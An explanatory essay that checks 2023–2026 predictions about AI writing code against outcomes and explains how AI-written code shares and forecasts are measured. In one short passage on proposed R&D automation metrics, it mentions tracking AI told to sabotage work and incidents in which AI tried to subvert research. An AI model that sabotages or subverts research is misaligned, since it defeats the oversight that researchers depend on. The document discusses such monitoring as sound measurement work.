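# Predictions about AI-written code and AI research assistants, 2023–2026, checked against what happened

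## What was predicted, and how a prediction is scored

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The six months ended that September, and people still disagree about whether the prediction came true.

Amodei's prediction is the best known of many. Between 2023 and 2026, many insiders, meaning executives and employees of the companies that build or sell AI systems, publicly predicted when AI would write most code, do a software engineer's job or work as a research assistant. Many of those dates have now passed. Checking the predictions mostly takes more than looking up numbers, as the 90% claim shows. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post from a year after the talk, John Gruber thought the figure might well be true by then of all the lines of code written in a day.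 Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly exercise in marking forecasts, marks the claim false "in the relevant sense", because Taylor doesn't accept lines of code as the relevant measure. A public scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists it as missed. Gruber was looking at a later month than Taylor and using a measure that Taylor rejects, and little of the disagreement is about what programmers were actually doing.

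The tools changed a good deal while people were making these predictions. Lau and Guo (2025), in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, reviewed 90 assistants and found three eras. Autocomplete came first, in 2021 and 2022. The code-hosting company GitHub launched Copilot in June 2021, and its announcement describes a tool "suggesting whole lines or entire functions" as the programmer types (GitHub, 2021). In 2023 and 2024 programmers increasingly asked a chatbot for code, often copying the answer from a browser window. After that came coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run code and tests, and continue over many steps without a person typing each change. Anthropic released its own agent, Claude Code, only the month before Amodei's talk. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, in early testing it finished in one pass tasks that would take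 a person 45 minutes or more. By November 2026, a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says this took 30 hours.

When people say that an agent "works for hours", they may mean that it runs for hours or that it completes tasks that would take a human expert hours. The research group METR uses the second measure, which it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The agent itself is usually several times faster than the expert. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, as one of its staff recalls in *I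 underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). By May, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable figures above 16 hours. In an example that Taylor collected, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. A scorer first has to decide whether those eight hours are the agent's running time or the time a human expert would need.

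### The five things a prediction must fix

Take an invented firm, Larkfield, whose chief executive says one June: "By next year AI will be writing most code." Suppose that in December of the next year AI drafts 54% of the lines that Larkfield's engineers merge. (Merged code is code accepted into a shared codebase that others build on or that the firm deploys, as opposed to scripts that someone runs once and discards.) That looks like a hit. But the chief executive never said whose work the sentence covered, what quantity it was about, how to count that quantity, by when it would happen, or with what confidence. The first four gaps can each reverse the verdict:

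| What the sentence leaves open | A reading that makes it true | A reading that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work | Larkfield's engineers: 54% | All professional programmers: 30% |
| What quantity | Lines of merged code: 54% | Hours of programming work that AI has taken over: 20% |
| How to count it | AI drafted the line: 54% | AI drafted the line and nobody edited it: 41% |
| By when | The end of next year: 54% | The start of next year: 33% |

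These figures are all AI-written shares except the 20%, which isn't a share of code but may well be the number Larkfield's engineers care about most. An AI-written share is the percentage of a defined body of code attributed to AI. Readers can interpret it only if they know which code was counted and what rule was used to attribute code to AI.

The speaker's confidence affects how much their score rises or falls with the result, but not whether the predicted event happened. A chief executive who was 55% sure and wrong loses a little, while one who was 99% sure and wrong loses much more.

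A version that anyone could score would be "In December of next year, AI will draft at least half of the lines merged at Larkfield, and I'm 80% sure." People rarely make predictions this specific on stage. Taylor calls rewriting a prediction this way "operationalizing" it, and *2025 in AI predictions* argues that this matters more as terms like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) become less useful. Operationalizing a prediction can take considerable work. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out to score Amodei's claim and needed a long appendix just to settle what "the code" should include.

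### Two readings and five verdicts

A scorer has to fill the gaps in a prediction, and can honestly read it either literally or charitably. A literal reading gives the words their ordinary meaning, so "most code" with no qualifier means most code everywhere. A charitable reading takes the narrowest plausible meaning that favours the speaker, such as most code "at our own company". Redwood Research's post explicitly reads Amodei's claim charitably, as one about Anthropic, but notes that a reader could reasonably take it to cover all professional software engineering, a reading on which the prediction scores worse.

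The narrow reading isn't necessarily the generous one, though. An AI company has its own tools and good reason to use them, which should raise its share of AI-written code. But it also writes a lot of unusual code, and a firm that builds near-identical web shops might find it easier to hand the work to AI. Which reading favours the speaker therefore depends on facts the scorer may not have. Defining both readings before looking at the numbers, and giving both verdicts where they differ, keeps the speaker's friends and critics from each picking the reading that suits them.

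Each prediction receives one of five verdicts. *Met on time* means it came true by the stated date. *Met late* means it came true after that date but by December 2026, and *not met* means the date passed and it still hadn't come true by then. *Still open* means the date is still ahead. *Not scorable* means the wording fits too many outcomes, or nobody has published the measurement needed to decide between them.

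"Not met" is a provisional verdict, since a prediction can later become "met late", and the length of the delay matters. A forecaster who expected a large change four months too soon understood the situation better than one who denied it was coming. A verdict of "not scorable" should not count in a forecaster's favor. If vague statements go unmarked while precise ones collect misses, the people who make the most useful predictions end up with the worst records. Greenblatt worried that checking Amodei's claim in public would add to an incentive not to make specific predictions, and promised to make a point of praising AI company chiefs who make meaningful short-term ones.

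### "May" and "will"

Confidence is the hardest of the five elements to recover afterwards, because speakers express it in small words such as "will" and "may". A speaker who says an event "will" happen is claiming near certainty. "May" is compatible with both a 10% chance and a 60% chance, so a speaker who uses it hasn't said anything false if the event doesn't happen, and earns little credit if it does. Scoring "may" as if it were "will" penalizes the speaker unfairly when the event doesn't happen and gives far too much credit when it does.

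Amodei expressed his confidence in several ways in his talk. In the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he says "I think" before the 90% claim and uses "may" for a second claim, that in twelve months AI could be writing essentially all code. That week a photo caption in Fortune (2025) changed the "may" to "will", though the article quoted him correctly. Elsewhere in the talk he gave a number, "maybe 70 or 80 percent", for a much larger forecast, that in two to four years AI models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any work a person can do on a computer. A scorer can easily use that number, but has to guess what probability "I think" stands for.

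Even words that sound definite can mean different probabilities to different readers. One forecaster in Taylor's collection, Aidan McLau, called it "likely (p=.6)" that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, during 2025. Many people would take "likely" to mean 80%, but the number in brackets removes the doubt. The prediction was wrong, and because McLau stated a probability, we can calculate the size of the error, which is modest.

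### Calibration and the log score

There are standard ways to score forecasts that come with probabilities. The simplest check is calibration. *Proper Scoring Rules* defines a forecast as calibrated when events given a certain probability happen that often. If Ana gives 70% to each of ten events, about seven should happen. If only three do, she is overconfident, and if all ten do, she is probably underconfident.

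Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that about half of all such predictions come true can say 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated without telling anybody anything. The log score picks up the difference. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A perfect score is 0 and everything else is negative.

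Suppose Ana gives the repaired Larkfield prediction 80% and Ben gives it 40%. If it comes true, Ana scores log₂(0.8) = −0.32 and Ben scores log₂(0.4) = −1.32. Ana is one bit ahead because she gave twice as much probability to what happened. If it fails, their scores depend on the probabilities they gave to failure, 20% and 60%. Ana scores −2.32 and Ben scores −0.74, so Ben is about 1.6 bits ahead.

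The log score is proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. A simpler rule would award the probability given to the actual outcome, such as 0.8 for an 80% forecast that comes true, but this rewards exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, illustrates the problem with the chance of rolling a six on a fair die. Under the simpler rule, the honest forecast of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. The log score also penalizes false certainty heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster almost nothing when the forecast is right and loses another 3.3 bits when it is wrong.

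### One miss and a run of misses

A calibrated forecaster who says 70% will be wrong three times in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence against them. Redwood Research's Greenblatt, who had expected the 90% claim to fail, estimated the likely gain over Amodei at a little over one bit, about what Ana gained over Ben above. Metaculus says that scores on individual questions aren't very informative and that only the aggregate over many questions is interesting.

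Several misses are stronger evidence than one, however. If Ana gives 70% to five unrelated events and none of them happens, either she was very unlucky (the chance is 0.3 to the fifth power, about 1 in 400) or the events she gives 70% happen less often than that. The direction of the misses also matters. Someone who is sometimes a year early and sometimes a year late has a noisy method, but if someone's dates are always too early, a reader can correct the next one by adding some months.

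Two things weaken this reasoning for predictions about AI. The first is that the events are related. Forecasts that AI would write most code, join the workforce and replace engineers by the same year all depend on the same guess about how fast models would improve, and if that guess is wrong, they all fail. Five such misses may count for little more than one. Metaculus adjusts for this in its tournaments by giving less weight to questions highly correlated with others.

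The other difficulty is how predictions are chosen for a collection. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but added that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive progress. In September 2026, one of the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger had proved correct, but the site sets out to log the loudest predictions, which are probably more likely to overestimate AI. Quieter predictions that underestimate AI are collected less often, though they do occur. A METR forecaster published predictions for the whole of 2026 on 14 January, then wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* after finding within weeks that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative.

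### Why the predictions matter

People follow these dates closely because much of AI research is programming. A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment and reads the result. If AI can do most of that, AI companies can use their current models to build the next ones faster, and claims that this has begun are already in the news. In November 2026, ABC News reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers the group's measurements on coding tasks and a staff member's model of when AI might take over nearly all AI research and development.

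Forecasts of that larger event vary a lot. Among those Taylor collected in 2025, Nikola Jurkovic's median date for the automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Greenblatt's, for full automation of research engineering at the leading company, was around the start of 2032. Nobody can score either forecast yet. A prediction about who writes the code within six months can be scored, and it comes from people who see the same trend from inside the companies. That is why Greenblatt asked Anthropic, which expected enormously powerful systems within 16 months, for more forecasts with clear terms over three to twelve months.

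Nobody knows how the share of code written by AI converts into a productivity gain, so it is unclear how much can be inferred about one from a forecast of the other. Greenblatt guessed in the Redwood Research post that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. A reader commented that engineers are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge, and that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising.

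## How companies count AI-written code

A company that reports what share of its code AI wrote chooses which code to count in both the numerator and the denominator. In one month at Larkfield, an invented firm, engineers merge 10,000 lines of code, of which AI wrote 6,000, people typed 3,000, and other programs generated 1,000. (Many codebases contain files that ordinary software writes automatically, such as lists of the exact version of each library in use.) The engineers also run 20,000 lines of throwaway scripts that month, 19,000 of them written by AI. The merged code arrives in pull requests, bundles of proposed changes that a colleague can review before they join the shared codebase. Nine in ten pull requests contain some AI-written code.

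| What Larkfield counts | AI-written | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines, without generated code | 6,000 | 9,000 | 67% |
| Merged lines plus throwaway scripts | 25,000 | 30,000 | 83% |
| Pull requests with any AI code | 9 in every 10 | 10 | 90% |

All four rows describe the same work, yet a prediction of 80% would be right by two of them and wrong by the other two. Real figures have the same problem. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes 75% for Google and 20% to 30% for some Microsoft repositories, and notes that these are different measurements.

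Companies can count only what their tools record, so the methods changed as programmers moved from autocomplete to agents.

### Characters accepted in the editor

An autocomplete tool runs inside the programmer's editor and can log every suggestion and whether the programmer accepts it. Companies calculate the share of AI-written code by dividing the amount of accepted AI text by all or part of the text that enters the editor.

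From the start, people were confused about which code the percentages covered. Axios corrected the headline of *GitHub sees uptick in coders using AI assistant* (2021) because the 30% it reported for GitHub Copilot held only for some programming languages. In June 2022, GitHub (2022) reported nearly 40% for popular languages such as Python, but only "in files where it's enabled". CIO Dive reported that GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, told investors the number came from telemetry, the usage data that Copilot sends back. The count excludes code written by people who never switched Copilot on, so the figure overestimates Copilot's share of all code.

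ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* gives a lower figure, 27% of users' code files on average. It also reports that programmers accepted 26% of the completions Copilot offered. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the second is an acceptance rate, which is a percentage of suggestions, not of code. A programmer who accepts all three suggestions that appear in a day and types everything else has an acceptance rate of 100% and an AI-written share close to zero.

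By February 2023 the share had grown, and GitHub was describing it less precisely. GitHub (2023) wrote that Copilot was behind an average of 46% of a developer's code, and 61% in Java. In a second post on the same day, GitHub captioned a chart with "up to 46% of all code". Neither post gives a formula, and an average over developers can be far from the share of all code. Suppose one programmer produces 9,000 lines, 90% of them by AI, and another produces 1,000 lines, 10% of them by AI. The average developer's share is 50%, but AI wrote 82% of the code. If the two percentages are swapped, the average is still 50%, but AI wrote only 18% of the code.

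Google did publish a formula. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that AI completed 50% of code characters, calculated as

share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + hand-typed characters)

This formula leaves out pasted text. In *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) added pastes to the denominator, except whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. For the same four weeks of March 2025, the share was 70.6% without pastes and 28.7% with them. These figures imply that Google's engineers pasted about 146 characters for every 100 they typed or accepted from AI.

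It's unclear whether the formula should count pasted text. One reason to leave it out is that someone who moves a function from one file to another hasn't written anything, but the formula then covers well under half of the text entering the editor. If pasted text is included, code that an engineer copies from a chatbot counts as human-written. Both versions also count text when it enters the editor, so a suggestion that an engineer accepts and deletes soon after still counts as AI-written.

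### Lines of merged code

Accepted text became a less reliable measure of AI-written code once agents were editing files themselves. An agent may write a function, run the tests, delete the function and try again. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page for a product that tracks software teams, gives the example of an engineer who accepts 200 AI-written lines while producing a 10-line pull request.

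The alternative is to start from the code that engineers merged and trace the source of each line. The company then divides the number of merged lines that it can trace to an agent by the total number of merged lines. This requires records of what the agent wrote and what entered the codebase, and a rule for matching them.

Anthropic publishes the rule it uses to count AI-written code for business customers of Claude Code. When an engineer merges a pull request, the system finds the Claude Code sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to two days after it. It compares the added lines with what Claude wrote, ignoring differences in spacing, capitals and quotation marks. It doesn't count a line as Claude's if the line contains only a bracket, or if developers have since changed the code by more than 20%. It leaves generated files out altogether.

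Anthropic describes the results as deliberately conservative and an underestimate of Claude Code's effect. That is fair about the numerator, since lines that Claude drafted go uncounted if the session fell outside the 21 days or someone heavily rewrote them. But leaving out generated files raises the AI share, because it shrinks the denominator. At Larkfield it accounts for the whole rise from 60% to 67%. If Larkfield's agents had run the programs that generated those 1,000 lines, the firm could credit the lines to AI under a looser rule and report 70%.

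Cursor sells a code editor with AI built in. According to its *AI Code Tracking API*, Cursor counts the lines that came from its autocomplete and agent and treats the rest as "non-AI", without trying to identify human work. In its sample record, a commit (a saved set of changes) adds 120 lines, 50 from autocomplete and 40 from the agent, which leaves 30. A person may have typed those 30 lines, copied them from a chatbot, or produced them with another company's agent. Each vendor's count will therefore be too low at a firm whose engineers use several AI tools.

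Matching can also fail for technical reasons. In a forum thread, *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a customer asked why Cursor's figures had changed. According to the reply, Cursor had refined the calculation, so figures for the same past period could now look different. Also according to the reply, automatic code formatting can break the match, and the method depends on analyzing a commit on the same machine where the AI wrote the code.

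Researchers have used a similar fraction. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, divides the agent's lines that survive into a commit by all lines in the commit. It separately reports a survival rate and a coding efficiency, which use different denominators. Suppose an agent produces 500 lines, including some that it later replaces, and has 300 lines in place when it finishes. The engineer keeps 240 of them and adds 160. The AI-written share is 240 out of 400, or 60%. The survival rate is 240 out of 300, or 80%, and the coding efficiency is 240 out of 500, or 48%. Only the 60% is a share of the committed code, but a company could quote the 80% to make that share look larger, or a critic the 48% to make it look smaller.

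### Commits and pull requests with any AI in them

Counting whole changes is easier than counting lines. The measure is the share of commits or pull requests in which AI took part. Anyone can attempt this for public code, because some agents work through their own accounts and others add their names to commit messages.

The count can overstate or understate how much code AI wrote. It overstates the amount when a small AI contribution is enough for a whole pull request to count. On Anthropic's dashboard, a pull request counts as "with Claude Code" if it contains a single line from Claude Code. Larkfield would still score 90% if each of those pull requests held one AI-written line and 200 lines typed by people.

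It also misses AI work that leaves no trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, describes many agents as "silent" because they change code under the developer's own name with no marker. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) checked a sample of 200 pull requests that a public dataset used by researchers treated as human work. In 5.5% of them, the pull request itself showed that an AI tool had written the code or the description (confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%). This is a minimum, because such a check can't detect AI use that leaves no mark in the pull request.

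Commit counts are also hard to compare because agents save their work at different intervals. Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents' public activity, finds about 3.4 commits per pull request for the agent Jules and about two for Copilot's agent. Replit's agent saves a checkpoint at every prompt. A team that switched from Copilot's agent to Jules could record 70% more AI commits while opening the same number of pull requests. Amplifying considers pull requests the cleaner unit, but can use them only for agents that open their own. When an agent runs in a terminal and its user opens the pull request, the agent doesn't appear in the pull request count.

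### All useful code, scripts included

Counting only merged code leaves out throwaway scripts, such as one that a researcher uses to plot a single result. If AI wrote that useful script, it did some of the researcher's programming. On this view, companies should measure AI's share of all useful code, merged or not.

Hardly anyone has the data to count useful AI-written code, because scripts sit on individual machines and disappear, and tools have recorded work outside the main editor poorly. Before the changes described in GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), the line counts for Copilot's command-line tool always showed zero suggested lines and could count the same edit twice. Companies also have to decide what "useful" means. If an agent writes four versions of a script and the fourth works, a company could reasonably count one script or four.

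This method usually gives a higher share than merged lines, because AI is easiest to use for throwaway code, where mistakes matter least. Voege, a software engineer quoted in an NPR report (Michigan Public, 2025), called AI great for "little tools that you'll use once", but hadn't seen evidence of a long-term gain in efficiency. The total also has no natural limit. If Larkfield's agents wrote another 20,000 lines of scripts next month on top of the same work, the share would rise from 83% to 90% with no change in the merged code.

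### Engineers' own estimates

The last method is to ask engineers. A survey needs no logs, and it can catch code that logs miss, such as code copied from a chatbot. But an engineer who says "AI writes about 80% of my code" hasn't said what counts as written by AI or what the total is, and may have been thinking of lines, tasks or hours.

People's estimates of how much code AI writes can be too high or too low. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discusses such errors for a related question, how much time AI saves. People may overestimate a new tool because it is new, then underestimate it once they are used to it and expect more. They may also stop mentioning a task that AI has taken over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. The same habits could easily distort estimates of AI-written code.

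Even someone with access to the logs may prefer not to give an exact figure. In the NPR report, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, said that Claude Code wrote most code but declined to give a percentage. He said the company was "still working on the science" of a precise number.

### What "written by AI" leaves out

Even if Larkfield settled on merged lines and measured them perfectly, the 60% figure wouldn't show who decided what the code should do. The lines count the same whether an engineer gave the agent one sentence or spent a day on a specification that left the agent little to decide.

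Engineers also get little or no credit for corrections. Under Anthropic's rule, a long line still counts as Claude's after an engineer fixes one wrong character in it, even if finding the mistake took an afternoon. The code editor Windsurf counts bytes and credits developers with their own edits, according to Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written*, so the same fix would count as one byte written by the engineer.

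Companies count code as "written by AI" whether an engineer studied it line by line or nobody read it, so these shares don't reflect how much review has changed. Chandra and Tabachnyk noticed in 2024 that programmers were increasingly reviewing code instead of writing it. Some have since stopped reviewing it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports data from Cursor in which the proportion of developers who let agents create commits without a manual check rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. For someone worried about whether people can still oversee the software they depend on, whether anyone reviewed the code probably matters more than the share written by AI.

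Some lines of code are also harder to write than others. Cognition says that AI is more likely to write boilerplate, the repetitive code that most programs need, and that programs often contain ten or a hundred times as much boilerplate as core logic. AI could therefore write more than 90% of a program while people still did the part that took most of the time. Programmers do other work too, and Axios wrote in 2021 that most spent less than half of their working time typing code.

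The hardest thing to work out is whether anyone would have written the code without AI. Suppose Larkfield's engineers typed 4,000 lines a month before they had AI, and now they type 3,000 and AI writes 6,000. If they would otherwise have carried on as before, AI has replaced 1,000 lines of human typing and added 5,000 that wouldn't have existed. Those 5,000 might be tests that the engineers always wanted but never had time to write, or features that no customer will use. The engineers type only a quarter less than before, but "AI writes 67% of our code" sounds as though AI has taken over 67% of their old job.

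### What researchers propose to measure instead

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research and development, and how that affects progress and human oversight. The share of code written by AI is not one of them, although they cite Google's figure as a sign that programmers have widely adopted AI coding tools.

| Source of the data | What Chan and colleagues would collect |
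|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage work; tests for misaligned behavior; how much less computing power a given performance needs each year |
| Surveys | Researchers' views on their use of AI and its benefits; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Monitoring of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert the research |
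| Company records | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; what the company uses its computing power for; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Measuring how researchers spend their time comes closest to showing what people hope to learn from a share of code. Software, perhaps itself using AI, would sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, directing an agent and reviewing the agent's output. Chan and colleagues would count a shift from writing code to directing and reviewing as strong evidence of automation. At Larkfield, this would replace four competing percentages with one set of hours. It wouldn't capture how tiring the reviewing was or any thinking done away from the desk, and employees may object to software that watches their screens.

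Another proposal would fill in the missing information about review by having a company randomly sample AI-generated work, such as pull requests and analyses of experiments. For each item, the company would record who checked it, what defects turned up, how serious they were and how long they took to find. The attribution problem applies here too, since people and AI often produce the work together, and the company may have to build a system that tags the AI's portions. Existing checks may also catch human mistakes better than AI ones.

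Companies already keep the records needed for some of the other measures. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing, which should rise as AI does work that people used to do. But it would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company started a larger training run. The number of researchers is just as hard to interpret. It might fall because AI is replacing them, or stay high because AI makes each one more valuable.

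Because of such ambiguities, Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They acknowledge that companies would supply most of the numbers and might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and they suggest that outside organizations check the results. They also warn that even with honest data, AI could automate nearly every research task while one task that only people could do, such as setting the direction of the work, still limited progress. Automating that last task might speed up research enormously but barely change the metrics.

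### Why the share is still worth having

Several of these measures require software, definitions or staff time that companies don't yet have, but companies can calculate the AI-written share from logs that the tools already produce. Chandra and Tabachnyk called this share a "rough measure of impact" and said its availability was one reason code completion was a sensible first use of AI at Google.

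The share of code written by AI is most useful for comparing groups measured in the same way. Google randomly assigned engineers to two groups of more than 2,500 people each. One group got a version of autocomplete that drew on more of the surrounding code, and the other kept the old version. After two weeks, the first group's share was 11% higher in relative terms, Tabachnyk and colleagues report. The treatment of pasted text could move the headline number from 71% to 29%, but it was much less of a problem for this comparison because Google applied one formula to both groups.

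There is some evidence that counts like these predict how productive developers say they are. GitHub's *Research* (2022) compared Copilot's usage data with developers' reports of their own productivity. The number of characters Copilot contributed and the number of suggestions developers kept both correlated with higher reported productivity. The acceptance rate had the strongest correlation, so the share of code written by AI was not the best predictor in the logs. The study also has the usual weaknesses of self-reported data.

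Cognition gives a different reason for using the share, which is that vendors can't easily inflate it. A vendor can raise its acceptance rate by offering fewer, safer suggestions, but its share would then fall because the AI would contribute less code. Cognition sells Windsurf and so has an interest in the number, but the reasoning holds as long as the counting rule stays fixed. Cognition says the percentage can help show whether a customer is getting more from the tool over time, but doesn't measure the customer's productivity.

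Until June 2025, Windsurf counted only accepted autocomplete suggestions as AI-written, and most customers saw shares of 30% to 50%. Cognition then began to count the edits made by Windsurf's agent as well, and the figures jumped overnight. Customers should now expect 85% or more, and Cognition's own figure was 94%. A team's share could have doubled without any change in how the team worked, so anyone who checks a forecast against such a series needs to know when the counting rule last changed.

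## The predictions of 2023 and 2024: coding assistants and the first "AI software engineer"

GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, first publicly extrapolated from Copilot's rising share of code in a 2022 CNBC interview, which NBC Connecticut reprints as *Microsoft's GitHub Copilot AI Is Making Rapid Progress*. He said that AI had written about 40% of code "where Copilot was enabled" and that he expected up to 80% within five years, but cautioned, "It's not an exact science".

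The 80% figure appears only in the reporter's paraphrase, which describes programmers accepting up to 80% of Copilot's suggestions. That would be an acceptance rate, but the article's summary presents it as a share of code. The phrase "up to" makes the prediction even harder to check, because a result of 50% would also fit it.

In 2023 Dohmke repeated the 80% prediction without a date. That June, *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) anticipated that "approximately 80% of code will be written with AI". The better-known version comes from a Freethink interview, *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code “sooner than later”*, published no later than 29 July, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it. In it, Dohmke said, "Sooner than later, 80% of the code is going to be written by Copilot." This is a much stronger claim, because it requires GitHub's own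 product to write more code than its users and all its competitors put together. Code arguably counts as written "with AI" even if a programmer only asks a chatbot for advice and then types every line.

The 2023 statement has no date, so it can't be scored. The 2022 forecast is still open until 2027, and it may even have been cautious if read charitably as a forecast about people who use Copilot. If GitHub's averages of 27% in June 2022 and 46% in February 2023 are comparable, a straight line through them reaches 80% around April 2024. Users of at least one rival product have passed that level, since Cognition now tells Windsurf customers to expect 85% or more. But Dohmke's forecast can't be counted as met without a similar figure for Copilot.

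The literal reading, 80% of all code, looks much further from what happened. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that just over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with a draft by an agent, counting agents from every company. The share of pull requests isn't the share of lines, but it's very unlikely that Copilot alone was writing 80% of the code.

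In a prediction that got less attention, Dohmke told Freethink that developers would still have to review all AI-written code for the foreseeable future. In the Cursor data described earlier, around 40% of developers were letting agents commit code without a manual check, though Dohmke may still be right that they should review it.

### Mostaque's five years

Dohmke insisted that AI wouldn't replace developers, but Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, thought it would. He told a Goldman Sachs symposium in London, "There's no programmers in five years," as Goldman Sachs' *Stability AI CEO says AI will prove more disruptive than the pandemic* records. Agarwal (2023), in *AI will replace programmers in 5 years*, had summarized the talk by 1 April 2023, so the five years end around spring 2028.

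The prediction is therefore still open. Taken literally, it requires every programmer to be gone in about 16 months, yet most pull requests on GitHub still start without a draft visibly written by an agent. A more charitable reading takes "programmer" to mean someone who types code for a living. That version is more likely to come true, because the share of pull requests started by agents was only 17% in March 2026 and more than doubled in six months.

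Mostaque made his prediction without hedges such as "may" or "I think". If a scorer treats it as 99% confidence, the penalty for a miss is 6.6 bits. He also described the AI of 2023 as a talented intern with a bad memory, so he expected very fast improvement.

### How 41% of some code became 41% of all code

Mostaque said that AI was already generating 41% of all new code on GitHub, a number people still repeat. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* traces it to GitHub's figure for Copilot users, which Mostaque extended to everyone.

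The size of the error depends on how much of GitHub's new code those people wrote. In 2023 Dohmke and colleagues analyzed a sample of about 930,000 Copilot users, when more than 100 million developers used GitHub. Copilot's users were probably far more active than the average account holder. If they were active enough to write a tenth of all new code, and AI wrote 41% of that tenth, then AI wrote about 4% of the total.

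Mostaque wasn't the first to use the wrong denominator for a figure about AI-written code. The Next Web's *GitHub claims its AI assistant is helping devs* (2021) reported Copilot's 30% as a share of all code on the platform, which The Next Web had to correct, as did Axios. In 2022, Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board, told a group of executives that developers had accepted 35% of Copilot's suggestions, and called this "a 35% increase in productivity". CNBC's article on Dohmke then said that Copilot had "added another 5%" to Hoffman's figure, treating an acceptance rate and a share of code as the same measure.

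Press coverage dropped more of the detail. The Decoder's *Github CEO thinks AI will write majority of code* explains in its text that the 40% came from developers using the tool, but its headline omits this. When Mostaque repeated his claim in another interview, The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left* gave the 41% as a share of "the code on GitHub". Without the word "new", the figure covers all code stored there since the site opened.

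Microsoft, which owns GitHub, correctly limited its claim to Copilot users. Bjarnason (2023), in *Here’s a ‘fun’ statistic. Microsoft says that among Copilot users*, quotes the company's claim from that May that 40% of the code these users were checking in was "AI-generated and unmodified". But Dohmke told Freethink that GitHub got its 46% by tracking how often people pressed the tab key and how much code Copilot wrote in those files, so Microsoft would have needed other data to know that the code was unmodified.

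Dubach prefers a measurement by DX, a firm that studies software teams. DX found that AI wrote 26.9% of production code across 4.2 million developers. That figure is well below Mostaque's 2023 claim, even though it was measured later.

### Devin's launch

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an early coding agent. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that it could use a command line, a code editor and a web browser, and could "independently complete tasks for you to review". Cognition's one-line summary of the post went further, calling Devin "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer", which is harder to read charitably. Both claims were about what Devin could already do, so they can be checked against its abilities at launch.

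The main evidence was a score on SWE-bench, a test built from 2,294 problems reported in popular open-source Python projects. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explains how it works. Each problem comes with the change that originally fixed it and at least one test that failed before that change and passed after it. The agent gets the problem description and the project's code as it stood at the time, but not the tests. After the agent edits the code, the examiners run the tests, and the problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

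Cognition tried Devin on a random quarter of the problems, with a limit of 45 minutes each. Devin solved 79 of 570, or 13.86%. The best earlier model had solved 1.96%, or 4.80% when told which files to edit. With 570 problems, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the lead is too large to be due to chance.

Cognition acknowledged that the comparison wasn't strict, because Devin could explore the whole project, run code and correct its own mistakes. These abilities seem to have mattered a lot, since 72% of successful runs took more than ten minutes. The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming* called the score "not outstanding" but significantly better than other models'. Devin had failed about six problems in seven, which was impressive for software in 2024 but would be a very poor result for an engineer.

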